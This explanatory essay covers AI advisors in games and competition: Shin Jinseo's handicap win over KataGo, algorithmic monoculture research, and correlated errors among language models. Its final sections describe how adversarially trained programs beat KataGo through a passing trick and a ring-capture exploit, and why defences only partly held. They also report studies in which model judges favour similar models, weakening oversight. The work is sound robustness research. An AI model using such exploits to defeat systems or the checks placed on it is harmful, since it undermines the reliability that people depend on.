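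Barthelemy applied this measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners, the engine's main line averaged between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. For experts, it was usually below 4 bits, but difficult lines were much more common when the evaluation was close to zero. About 64% of the positions were within one pawn of equality. Barthelemy concludes that evaluations are often of limited practical use and that engines should also show players how complex the line behind an evaluation is.

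These results come from a formula with assumed skill levels, not from tests of real players. The formula also has a weakness that matters most in level positions. If two moves are equally good, Δ is zero and the player has only a 50% chance of choosing the "best" one, which the formula treats as maximum difficulty. But choosing the other move doesn't weaken the player's position, so some of the difficulty that the formula finds near equality is harmless.

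A better measure would be how often a player of a given strength makes a costly mistake. For now, players and their assistants mostly judge this from experience, as Caruana's team did when it looked for sidelines with a safety net.

### Predicting a particular opponent

An engine's advice doesn't take into account who the opponent is, so a player who knows the opponent can sometimes do better by choosing a different move. Before a 2016 game against Arild Haugen, Edwards looked up how Haugen had handled the same opening. Engines rated a quiet pawn move highest on move 9. Haugen had previously responded to a knight retreat in a predictable way, so Edwards chose the retreat and prepared a pawn advance to follow it. The line didn't force a win, but it gave his pieces active play. Edwards won the game and reached the final as a result.

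In the final, Thomas Schwetlick did the opposite, opening with a forcing line that Edwards had already faced three times and drawn each time. Edwards considered this poor preparation, since Schwetlick could have found those games in a database.

Software could eventually do this job too. Developers could train a network like Maia, which predicts human moves in general, on one player's games. KataGo's handicap mode works on a related principle. Its developers trained a copy with a large search budget against a copy with a small one, so the stronger copy learned which moves a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. But this models a weaker program and includes nothing about what a particular person has studied, which may have mattered in July 2026, when the world's best Go player faced KataGo.

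### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

South Korea's Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match with a two-stone handicap. He placed two black stones before White's first move, and White received only half a point in compensation, which gave him a lead worth about 18 points at the start. In the third game, KataGo estimated his chance of winning at 99% from the outset, according to a Hong Kong report, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026).

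The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move once they ran out. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while he thought, according to 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

The most complete explanation of how Shin won comes from Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in August 2026 for the blog Donkeyspace. It is one commentator's interpretation, though Shin's own remarks support parts of it.

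In game 1 KataGo made a very unusual third move. Shin took this as a sign that it was playing to exploit him instead of choosing the best moves. According to Morse, Shin therefore defended too much, later felt forced to play too aggressively, and lost the fight he started. Morse also suspected at first that the handicap mode was on, but he now thinks it was off and can't explain the move. So Shin seems to have lost the game because he tried to guess what KataGo was doing from a single odd move.

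In game 2 Shin chose the flying knife, a long and complicated corner sequence. It fills much of the board, leaving White less room to catch up. KataGo's search could not account for an opponent who had studied this sequence for years. Morse says a corner that looked very hard to play was "just all a pattern that he knew", and that Shin had learned the right answers from KataGo itself.

Shin needed more than memory to win the game. He said afterwards that his opening plan had worked, but that the pressure grew in the middle game and at one point he thought he would lose. He had to survive a fight on his own, and won by 4.5 points after 299 moves.

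In game 3 Shin avoided fighting altogether and won by 11.5 points in 221 moves (서울신문, *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승*, 2026). He had begun about 18.5 points ahead, so KataGo gained only seven points. Morse thinks Shin gave up many of those points on purpose, choosing slightly inferior moves that settled parts of the board and left fewer chances to go wrong.

This is the same calculation as choosing the certain draw over the difficult win. Winning by 18 points counts the same as winning by half a point, so Shin could give up points to keep the game simple. An engine that minimises lost points would count each of those moves as a small mistake. The strategy wouldn't work in an even game, where he would have no spare points to give up.

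The result was still surprising. Morse says that FineArt, another superhuman program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals at this handicap. If Shin had only a 10% chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two of three was about 3%. But those casual games allow one minute a move, and Shin had hours. The handicap mode, which Morse thinks would have made the fighting in game 2 harder, also appears to have been off. Three games are too few to tell how much of the result came from Shin's play and how much from the settings. The sponsors plan to hold the match every year and may turn on more of KataGo's features, which would help to separate the two.

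Morse says Shin did not exploit KataGo's known weaknesses. He thinks Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of the resulting positions was better. If he is right, the engine is most useful to a player for judging positions, which is also the hardest skill to take into a game.

Shin told a Busan newspaper the next day that he didn't think he had won, and that a human would still struggle to hold out in an even game (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*). He had asked for the two stones himself. He recalled becoming confident before move 100, when he expected the territories to change little even if he gave up some points, which fits Morse's account of how Shin simplified.

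### Learning from engines

A player who can't consult the engine during a game benefits most by learning lessons from it that apply to new positions. Chess computers helped with this long before they were superhuman. In *Training with AI* (2023), Gaessler and Piezunka studied players who got access to chess computers at different times as the machines spread. The computers made players stronger by substituting for human training partners, who were scarce in some places. But the computers didn't make typical human mistakes, so players who trained with them didn't learn to exploit those mistakes.

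Superhuman engines seem to teach general lessons too, since Go professionals improved after 2016 even in positions they could hardly have memorised. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tried to teach such lessons to chess players. They searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples, then found chess positions that illustrated each concept. Four grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices. All four did better on new positions based on the same concepts.

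The study had only four players, so it shows that such teaching may be possible but doesn't measure how well it works. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from realising that the answers would be unusual. The grandmasters also had a background that most players lack, which equipped them to work out why AlphaZero's moves were good.

Morse sees this difference among Go players. He tells Lantz that weaker players are too confident that a move is right once KataGo agrees with it, and that they start treating the game as if it had an answer sheet. Morse makes a prediction before he looks at KataGo's answer, so he has a prediction to correct. He might guess that a change in the move order will gain half a point, then find that KataGo rates it three points worse and try to work out why.

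Asking questions this way can also reveal the engine's mistakes. Morse says that when Shin Jinseo comments on his own games, he sometimes names KataGo's recommended move and explains why he thinks it is wrong. Shin told 김 that AI is something to understand rather than imitate.

Following advice without understanding it can hurt a player even when the advice is correct, because the player may not find the right follow-up moves, as with the corner patterns in Go. If the advice is wrong, as it was for Edwards's bishop move, only someone with an independent reason to doubt it is likely to check.

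The chess and Go records contain little sign that players have lost skill by relying on engines. But professionals in both games regularly have to play without one, in public and for money, which soon exposes anyone who only copies moves. Correspondence players don't face this test, so someone who lets the engine choose every move can draw for years without their results revealing that their own chess is getting worse.

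## Why a better advisor can make a whole field worse off

A chess player who follows bad engine advice usually harms only their own result, but if every company in an industry follows the same bad advice, they all make the mistake at once. Relying on one advisor can therefore make an industry's worst outcomes more likely, even if that advisor is more accurate than the ones it replaced.

Suppose ten firms must each decide whether to enter a new market, and any firm that decides wrongly fails. They can all consult one advisor that is right 90% of the time, or each can use its own advisor, which is right 80% of the time but makes mistakes independently of the others.

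| | One shared advisor, right 90% of the time | Ten independent advisors, right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that no firm fails | 90% | 10.7% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 10% | 3.3% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10% | 0.00001% |

The shared advisor halves the average number of failures, but one time in ten it causes every firm to fail. If each failure does the same harm however many other firms fail, the shared advisor is better. But the survivors may be able to serve the customers of one or two failed firms and not those of eight, so the harm may grow faster than the number of failures. If it grows with the square of that number, the average harm is 10 with the shared advisor and 5.6 with independent advisors.

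### Why each firm adopts an algorithm that hurts them all

In this example, the shared advisor does harm only in occasional bad cases. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a more accurate algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions.

In the main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The candidates have true values x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ, which are the same for both firms but which neither can observe. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. The two evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

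The result depends on two conditions:

- **Independence helps.** When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is worth more on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second therefore does better with a fresh ranking than with the next name on its rival's list.
- **A worse-informed rival helps.** The firm that hires second does better on average if the other firm used a less accurate ranking, which is less likely to have removed the best candidate.

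If both conditions hold, then however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does. Yet both firms would be better off if neither adopted it.

If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the firms' own evaluators, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator, because independence helps. Suppose the algorithm improves until the firm does equally well with either. If it alone switched back to its evaluator, its payoff would not change, but it would gain if its rival also switched back, because the rival's evaluator is less accurate than the algorithm. Both firms would therefore gain by giving up the algorithm together. If the algorithm then gets very slightly better, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, even though both would still be better off without it.

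In a numerical example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The evaluators and the algorithm rank them according to the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

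| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each then averages 1.236, but would have averaged 1.242 if both had kept their evaluators.

The firms' incentives can lead them to the worse result even when both know every number in the table. If one firm gave up the algorithm on its own, it would fall to 1.229 and its rival would rise to 1.277. Warning the firms about monoculture wouldn't change this. They would need a binding agreement or a rule imposed from outside. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver because each chooses the route that is fastest for them.

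### How much the firms can lose

In the numerical example, the firms both adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if its accuracy falls within a narrow range. If the algorithm puts the best candidate first less than about 59.3% of the time, a firm whose rival uses it does better to keep its own evaluator. Above about 60.5%, the firms do better sharing the algorithm than both using their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan find the same pattern more generally under the Mallows model, with the loss arising when the algorithm is only modestly better than private judgement.

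The calculated losses are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, welfare falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. But if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the hire produces, sharing the algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

The conditions also fail in some reasonable models. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of imperfect rankings, the second firm does exactly as well with its rival's ranking as with a fresh one, so sharing does no harm. With 15 candidates and a certain pattern of errors, a firm can even do better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

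Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, worked out how large the loss can get with any number of firms and advisors. They assume that no hire has negative value and that, for any two candidates, the advice is at least as likely to rank them correctly as incorrectly. Firms that each choose their own best source of advice then together get at least half the total value they could have had from the best combination of sources.

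The loss can come close to that limit. Suppose one candidate is worth 1, another is worth almost 1, and a large number of others are worth nothing. One shared ranking puts the best candidate first and the rest in random order. Another puts both good candidates near the top, in random order. If every firm used the second ranking, they would hire both. But once every firm uses the first ranking, none gains by switching, so they almost always hire only one of the two.

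Systematically biased advice can do more damage. If the right order is only guaranteed to be at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the best possible total can be up to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times what the firms get. This ratio is at most 2 when δ is 0 and 5 when δ is one half. With no limit on the bias, the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

Kleinberg and colleagues find their result reassuring, and it mostly is for average quality, but it doesn't cover the extra harm when many firms fail together. It also compares the outcome only with what firms could achieve using the advisors they still have. If they have all closed their research departments, the best combination of advisors available to them no longer includes the judgement those departments provided.

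### Can one system replace many?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. In hiring, the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so a bad ranking changes who gets them, and a person whom one firm passes over may be the next firm's first choice. With two jobs, three candidates and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out whether or not the firms share a ranking. Critics often compare monoculture to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. That comparison fits hiring poorly, but it does fit the ten firms entering a new market, because nothing limits how many of them can fail.

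Their main reply is that a single system, called an ensemble, can combine the judgements of several advisors. Suppose the ten firms pool their ten independent advisors and all follow the majority, tossing a coin if the vote is tied. The majority is right 98% of the time, although each advisor is right only 80% of the time. On average 0.2 firms fail, compared with one under the original shared advisor and two under separate advisors.

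Hedden and Raghavan also simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates whose values had a standard deviation of 1. Each firm's estimate of a candidate had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms that shared one estimate made the worst hires. Firms with separate estimates did better, and firms that shared the average of all the estimates did slightly better still. With ten firms, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to about 0.16, and every hire draws on all ten estimates.

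These simulations measure the average quality of the hires, and on that measure the reply works. It is weaker when the main danger is that all the firms fail together. The ten firms that follow the majority all fail together 2% of the time. This is a fifth as often as with the original shared advisor, but with separate advisors it almost never happens.

### Do the members make independent errors?

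The ensemble is so accurate because its members make different mistakes. Suppose instead that in 10% of cases all ten advisors are wrong for the same reason. In the other cases they err independently, and each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is now wrong about 10.1% of the time, so the ensemble is no better than the original shared advisor. Adding more members of the same kind can't reduce its error rate below 10%.

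Separate advisors with the same blind spot don't protect the firms either, since all ten still fail together at least 10% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan use this point against critics of monoculture, whose models assume that separate decision makers err independently. Human recruiters share biases, for example in favour of attractive candidates, and hiring algorithms often learn from overlapping data.

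A developer may be able to make some errors independent across models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. That depends on what causes the errors. Many training methods involve random choices, and if an error comes from an unlucky choice, retraining with new random choices may avoid it. For methods that are stable in a certain sense, the chance that every model fails on the same case shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

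Retraining doesn't help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose 1% of good applicants have an unusual background. A random sample of 100 good applicants has about a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then reject such people. With a sample of 500, the chance of missing them falls to 0.7%.

A vendor could therefore give each client a separately trained version of its model. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's conditions, clients should want this, because a firm prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate one that its rival also has. But separate training would remove only the shared errors that come from chance in training. The clients would still share any errors caused by gaps in the data.

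### Who would build the ensemble?

Hedden and Raghavan admit that an ensemble may not be practical. To combine the judgements of hiring managers at many firms, someone would have to keep asking all of them, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. One firm might give candidates a personality test and another might study their social media, but a central developer may not think doing both is worth the cost.

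They reply that competition limits the harm, because a firm that finds information its rivals lack can hire the good people they overlook. This would preserve some independent judgement, but it also gives the firm a reason not to share what it found. Firms are therefore unlikely to contribute their best information to an ensemble unless someone pays or forces them to.

People who rely on AI advice may also form fewer independent judgements. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who, in learning about their own situation, also add a little to what everyone knows. AI advice that saves them the effort of learning also removes that contribution. In the model, more accurate advice helps up to a point, after which people can be worse off because shared knowledge declines. Better ways to pool human knowledge always help in the model, which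 supports the case for ensembles as long as people still produce knowledge to pool.

An ensemble can also end up learning from itself. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a single AI system learns from people's beliefs, and people adjust their beliefs to its output. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting people's views reliably improves what they learn across different social networks. Replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

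Hedden and Raghavan think the most serious objection is that people in a monoculture may explore too little. Suppose people repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record. If the better option has bad luck early on, people who share one record may never try it again. If several groups keep separate records, one of them may keep trying it and discover that it is better. In simulations of 1,000 choices, people who shared a record failed more often to identify the better option. Underexploration is less of a problem in hiring, because firms can't all employ the same person and have to try others. Many online platforms also deliberately test uncertain options.

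### What counts as too much agreement

To find out whether advisors err independently, researchers compare how often they agree with how often independent advisors would. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the simplest baseline for their rate of agreement on yes-or-no questions is:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time should therefore agree on 68% of questions. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. Both are still right 80% of the time, but they agree on 76% of questions, even though neither influences the other and they share no flaw.

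In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) studied 72 language models that had answered about 14,000 exam questions. Once they allowed for how hard each question was, the models' apparent excess agreement shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The correction has its own weakness, because they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, since any question these models all missed counted as hard. When they added other developers' models, the excess reappeared. So monoculture may be hardest to detect where it is strongest. Jo and colleagues also prove that with a flexible enough baseline, any pattern of agreement can look like the result of independent answers.

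The ten firms suffer the same damage whether their advisors fail together because of a shared flaw or because the question is hard. But replacing some of the advisors with different ones can help if they share a flaw, and won't help if the question is equally hard for every available advisor.

### Which assumptions hold for rivals in a contest?

Firms that hire from the same pool hinder each other only by taking candidates. In a contest, a plan's value also depends on how the other side responds, which changes the effects a shared advisor can have.

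In a zero-sum contest such as chess, a shared advisor can't leave both players worse off. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) shows that extra information can't hurt the player who receives it in such a game, so a chess player has no reason to refuse an engine's advice.

In general-sum contests, information can leave everyone worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example by Bassan and colleagues in which two players guess the colour of a card, red or black, and the second player hears the first one's guess. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player names the colour the first did not, and each gets $3 on average. When both know it, both name it and get only $2 each.

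The card players make no mistakes and lose because their information is perfect, whereas firms that share a hiring algorithm stop losing once it is accurate enough. An advisor as far ahead of people as a chess engine would probably be too accurate to cause the loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe, but it could still leave rivals worse off in a general-sum contest.

Some contests reward doing what others do. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) studies people who want to act correctly but also to act like one another. Better public information always helps them if they have no useful information of their own, but it can help or hurt if they do. *Social Value of Information* (Angeletos et al.) points out that the harm depends on coordination being bad for society, which it often isn't.

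In other contests, competitors gain by being different. Only one drug company can patent a given compound, so companies with the same advisor have a reason not to all pursue its top suggestion. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) gives an example with two producers who each choose between a product worth 3 and one worth 2, and who split the value if they choose the same one. At equilibrium, each picks the more valuable product 80% of the time, and together they create an average value of 3.6. If each picked it only 60% of the time, the average would be 3.8, the most they can create if both randomise in the same way. Competition therefore makes the producers differ, but not enough to create the most total value.

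Raghavan assumes that producers can vary how they use a shared tool and do so when it helps them. Rivals who hand the whole decision to their advisors may not get the benefit of this variation. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people began to choose differently from one another when the payoffs rewarded it, while language models kept making similar choices.

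## How alike AI advisors are and how they fail

Rivals who buy advice from different AI companies may still get much the same advice. Most of the evidence concerns language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can act as general advisors. Researchers give many models the same questions and check how often they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are better evidence that models are alike than shared right answers, since two good advisors will often agree because both are right.

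### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the largest comparison. They used data from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions and the other with 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

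On the first leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies, so buying from a different company did little to avoid shared errors. Accuracy mattered more, and the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company or a basic design added 7 or 8 points to agreement, and the more accurate pairs were again more alike.

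Some products are almost duplicates. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A firm using one to check the other would have learned almost nothing.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their measure adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

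similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity score is 0 for two models that agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 for two that always agree. Two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 81% of the time. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is about 0.52. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers don't count as disagreeing completely.

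Both studies use baselines that assume every question is equally hard, so the reanalysis by Jo and colleagues suggests that the raw figures overstate how much the models share particular flaws.

Rivals can make fewer shared mistakes even as their advisors become more alike. Suppose two models are both wrong on the same 20% of questions, and give the same wrong answer in half of those cases. They share a mistake on 10% of all questions. If their successors are both wrong on only 5% of questions but give the same wrong answer in 80% of those cases, they share a mistake on 4%. Disagreement between the models might warn a careful user, but the chance of it when both are wrong would have fallen from 50% to 20%.

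### Second opinions from other models

A rival could try to avoid these mistakes by asking several models and following the majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but its answer did not always win the vote.

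The vote would have been far more accurate if the models had erred independently, like the ten firms' pooled advisors. A vote may still help someone who doesn't know which model is best, but it is much less informative than 15 independent opinions would be.

Asking one model to mark another's work has a similar problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy.

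Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). That comparison exaggerates the problem, because 20 good, independent recruiters would also all reject an unqualified applicant. The simulation shows that the models made similar decisions, but not how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

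### Forecasts and the people who read them

A strategic advisor mostly has to judge what will happen next, rather than answer exam questions with known answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had already been settled, so Spiro could calculate each model's error as its forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Excluding the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the result.

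Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle with some noise. The correlation between their errors is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the errors are all measured against the same outcomes. Suppose half of the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters independently give random probabilities centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same questions.

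All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. They were also less accurate than the Metaculus community, with average squared errors of 0.16 to 0.18 against the community's 0.08. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. These models are old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well today's models forecast.

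Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's forecast just before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but both could have been moving towards the truth. After adjusting for this, when the models' forecast was 10 points above the community's, the community's forecast rose by an extra 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.3 to 0.7.

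This is good evidence against a large effect in the first few months, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Few forecasters could have been relying on ChatGPT by February 2023, and the models whose influence Spiro measured didn't exist yet. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and the site reports the median forecast, which a few copied forecasts would barely change. So we still don't know how much AI errors carry over into human forecasts now that far more people use AI.

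Another of Spiro's results suggests that errors may have passed from people to the models, through the human writing the models learned from. Before ChatGPT, the community's forecasts were already too high or too low on roughly the same topics as the models' later forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87. With only five topics, this could be chance (p = 0.053). If the models did learn these biases from people, a person checking a model's forecast would often miss a mistake because they would have made it too.

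### When it pays to be different

Rivals sometimes want to choose differently from each other, as when two drug companies have the same list of promising compounds. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. In one condition, any valid answer was enough. In the other two, participants earned a reward for matching an unseen partner or for differing from one. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times under each condition.

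The table shows how often two answers matched.

| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the reward for differing, but two copies of a model still gave the same answer in more than a quarter of cases. Their written reasoning usually contained the right idea of picking something obscure, but two copies often picked the same obscure answer. Some models did much worse than others. When it should have differed, Gemma 3 matched its own copy 93% of the time, compared with only 11% for DeepSeek-R1.

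Choosing a different product removed most of the overlap here, but it often doesn't for exam mistakes. One reason may be that these questions have many acceptable answers, so small differences between models can lead to different choices. An exam question often has one especially plausible wrong answer that all the models choose.

Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make the answers more varied. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced the overlap between copies. Telling each copy to answer as a person with a particular age, job and background also reduced it. People still did better in both cases. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered the overlap by only about 2 points.

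A more effective method was to have the model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Two copies of the same model then matched 12% of the time and two different models 3%, about as rarely as two people. The models could produce enough answers and randomise fairly well, but didn't do so unprompted when it would have been rewarded. A rival who needs a mixed strategy should ask for a list of options and choose among them separately at random, for instance with dice.

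### Better ideas from each person, fewer ideas in total

People who use AI help tend to produce better ideas individually but more similar ones as a group. In an experiment by Meincke and colleagues (2025), described by Youngblood and colleagues, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The people who worked without AI all had different ideas. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with others, and nine people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Studies of short stories also found that AI help made each story more creative but the stories more alike.

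A person may not notice this from their own work. In another experiment that Youngblood and colleagues cite, each participant's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a tool that didn't use AI, and the range narrowed only across the whole group. So a company could check that its own list of ideas is varied and still have much the same list as its rivals.

These experiments pooled ideas from people who never saw one another's work. Results differ when people and models build on each other's ideas. In one study, each member of a network chose a story from a neighbour and rewrote it. Networks of only AI agents began with the most variety, but networks that mixed people and AI agents became more varied after several rounds. The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and plots that later members could develop. Combining models from different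 families also helped somewhat.

In a search task, models left alone settled on a single strategy in 99% of rounds. Chains that alternated people and models did better than chains of only people or only models, and kept more variety than the model-only chains. Human groups can also preserve a strategy that a machine has found. In one experiment, three trained AI agents in the first generation introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only one person in 600 discovered alone. It survived through four later generations made up entirely of people.

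All of these groups shared their work, which rivals have good reason not to do. A company could still organise its own staff and models this way. It would probably get more varied ideas than if each employee asked the same model separately, but nobody has tested whether that would make the company less predictable to a competitor.

### How weak programs beat superhuman Go engines

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to brittleness, the tendency to perform well in ordinary cases but fail badly in unusual or hostile ones. The clearest example comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available engine.

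An engine normally learns by playing against itself. These attackers instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. When an attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attackers began to win.

The first attacker exploited a technicality in the scoring rules by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without searching ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new attacker against the repaired version.

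The second attacker found a deeper weakness. It steered games towards positions where a group of KataGo's stones formed a ring. KataGo misjudged how safe the ring was and let the attacker capture it. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

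The attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they were otherwise terrible at Go and lost to amateurs. A rating based on ordinary games would never reveal this, because such ratings rest on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones.

Other engines had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman engine. Those rates are low, but a program this weak should win almost none. Human experts learned the method and used it to consistently beat several superhuman engines without a computer's help.

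KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups of stones but fail for rings. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has trained on too few examples to learn the exceptions. It seems to need far more examples than people, who usually understand the idea after a few.

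### What the defences achieved

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, the May 2023 version beat the original attacker in 94% of games even without searching ahead. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version with search on.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and other defences. For one defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The table shows how well newly trained attackers did against versions of KataGo that all played at superhuman strength.

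| Defended engine | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

The new attackers mostly used variations on the ring that people find only slightly different. One found an unrelated trick and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, though it did worse when KataGo searched further ahead. Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's older design caused the weakness. They built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and ring attacks beat it too.

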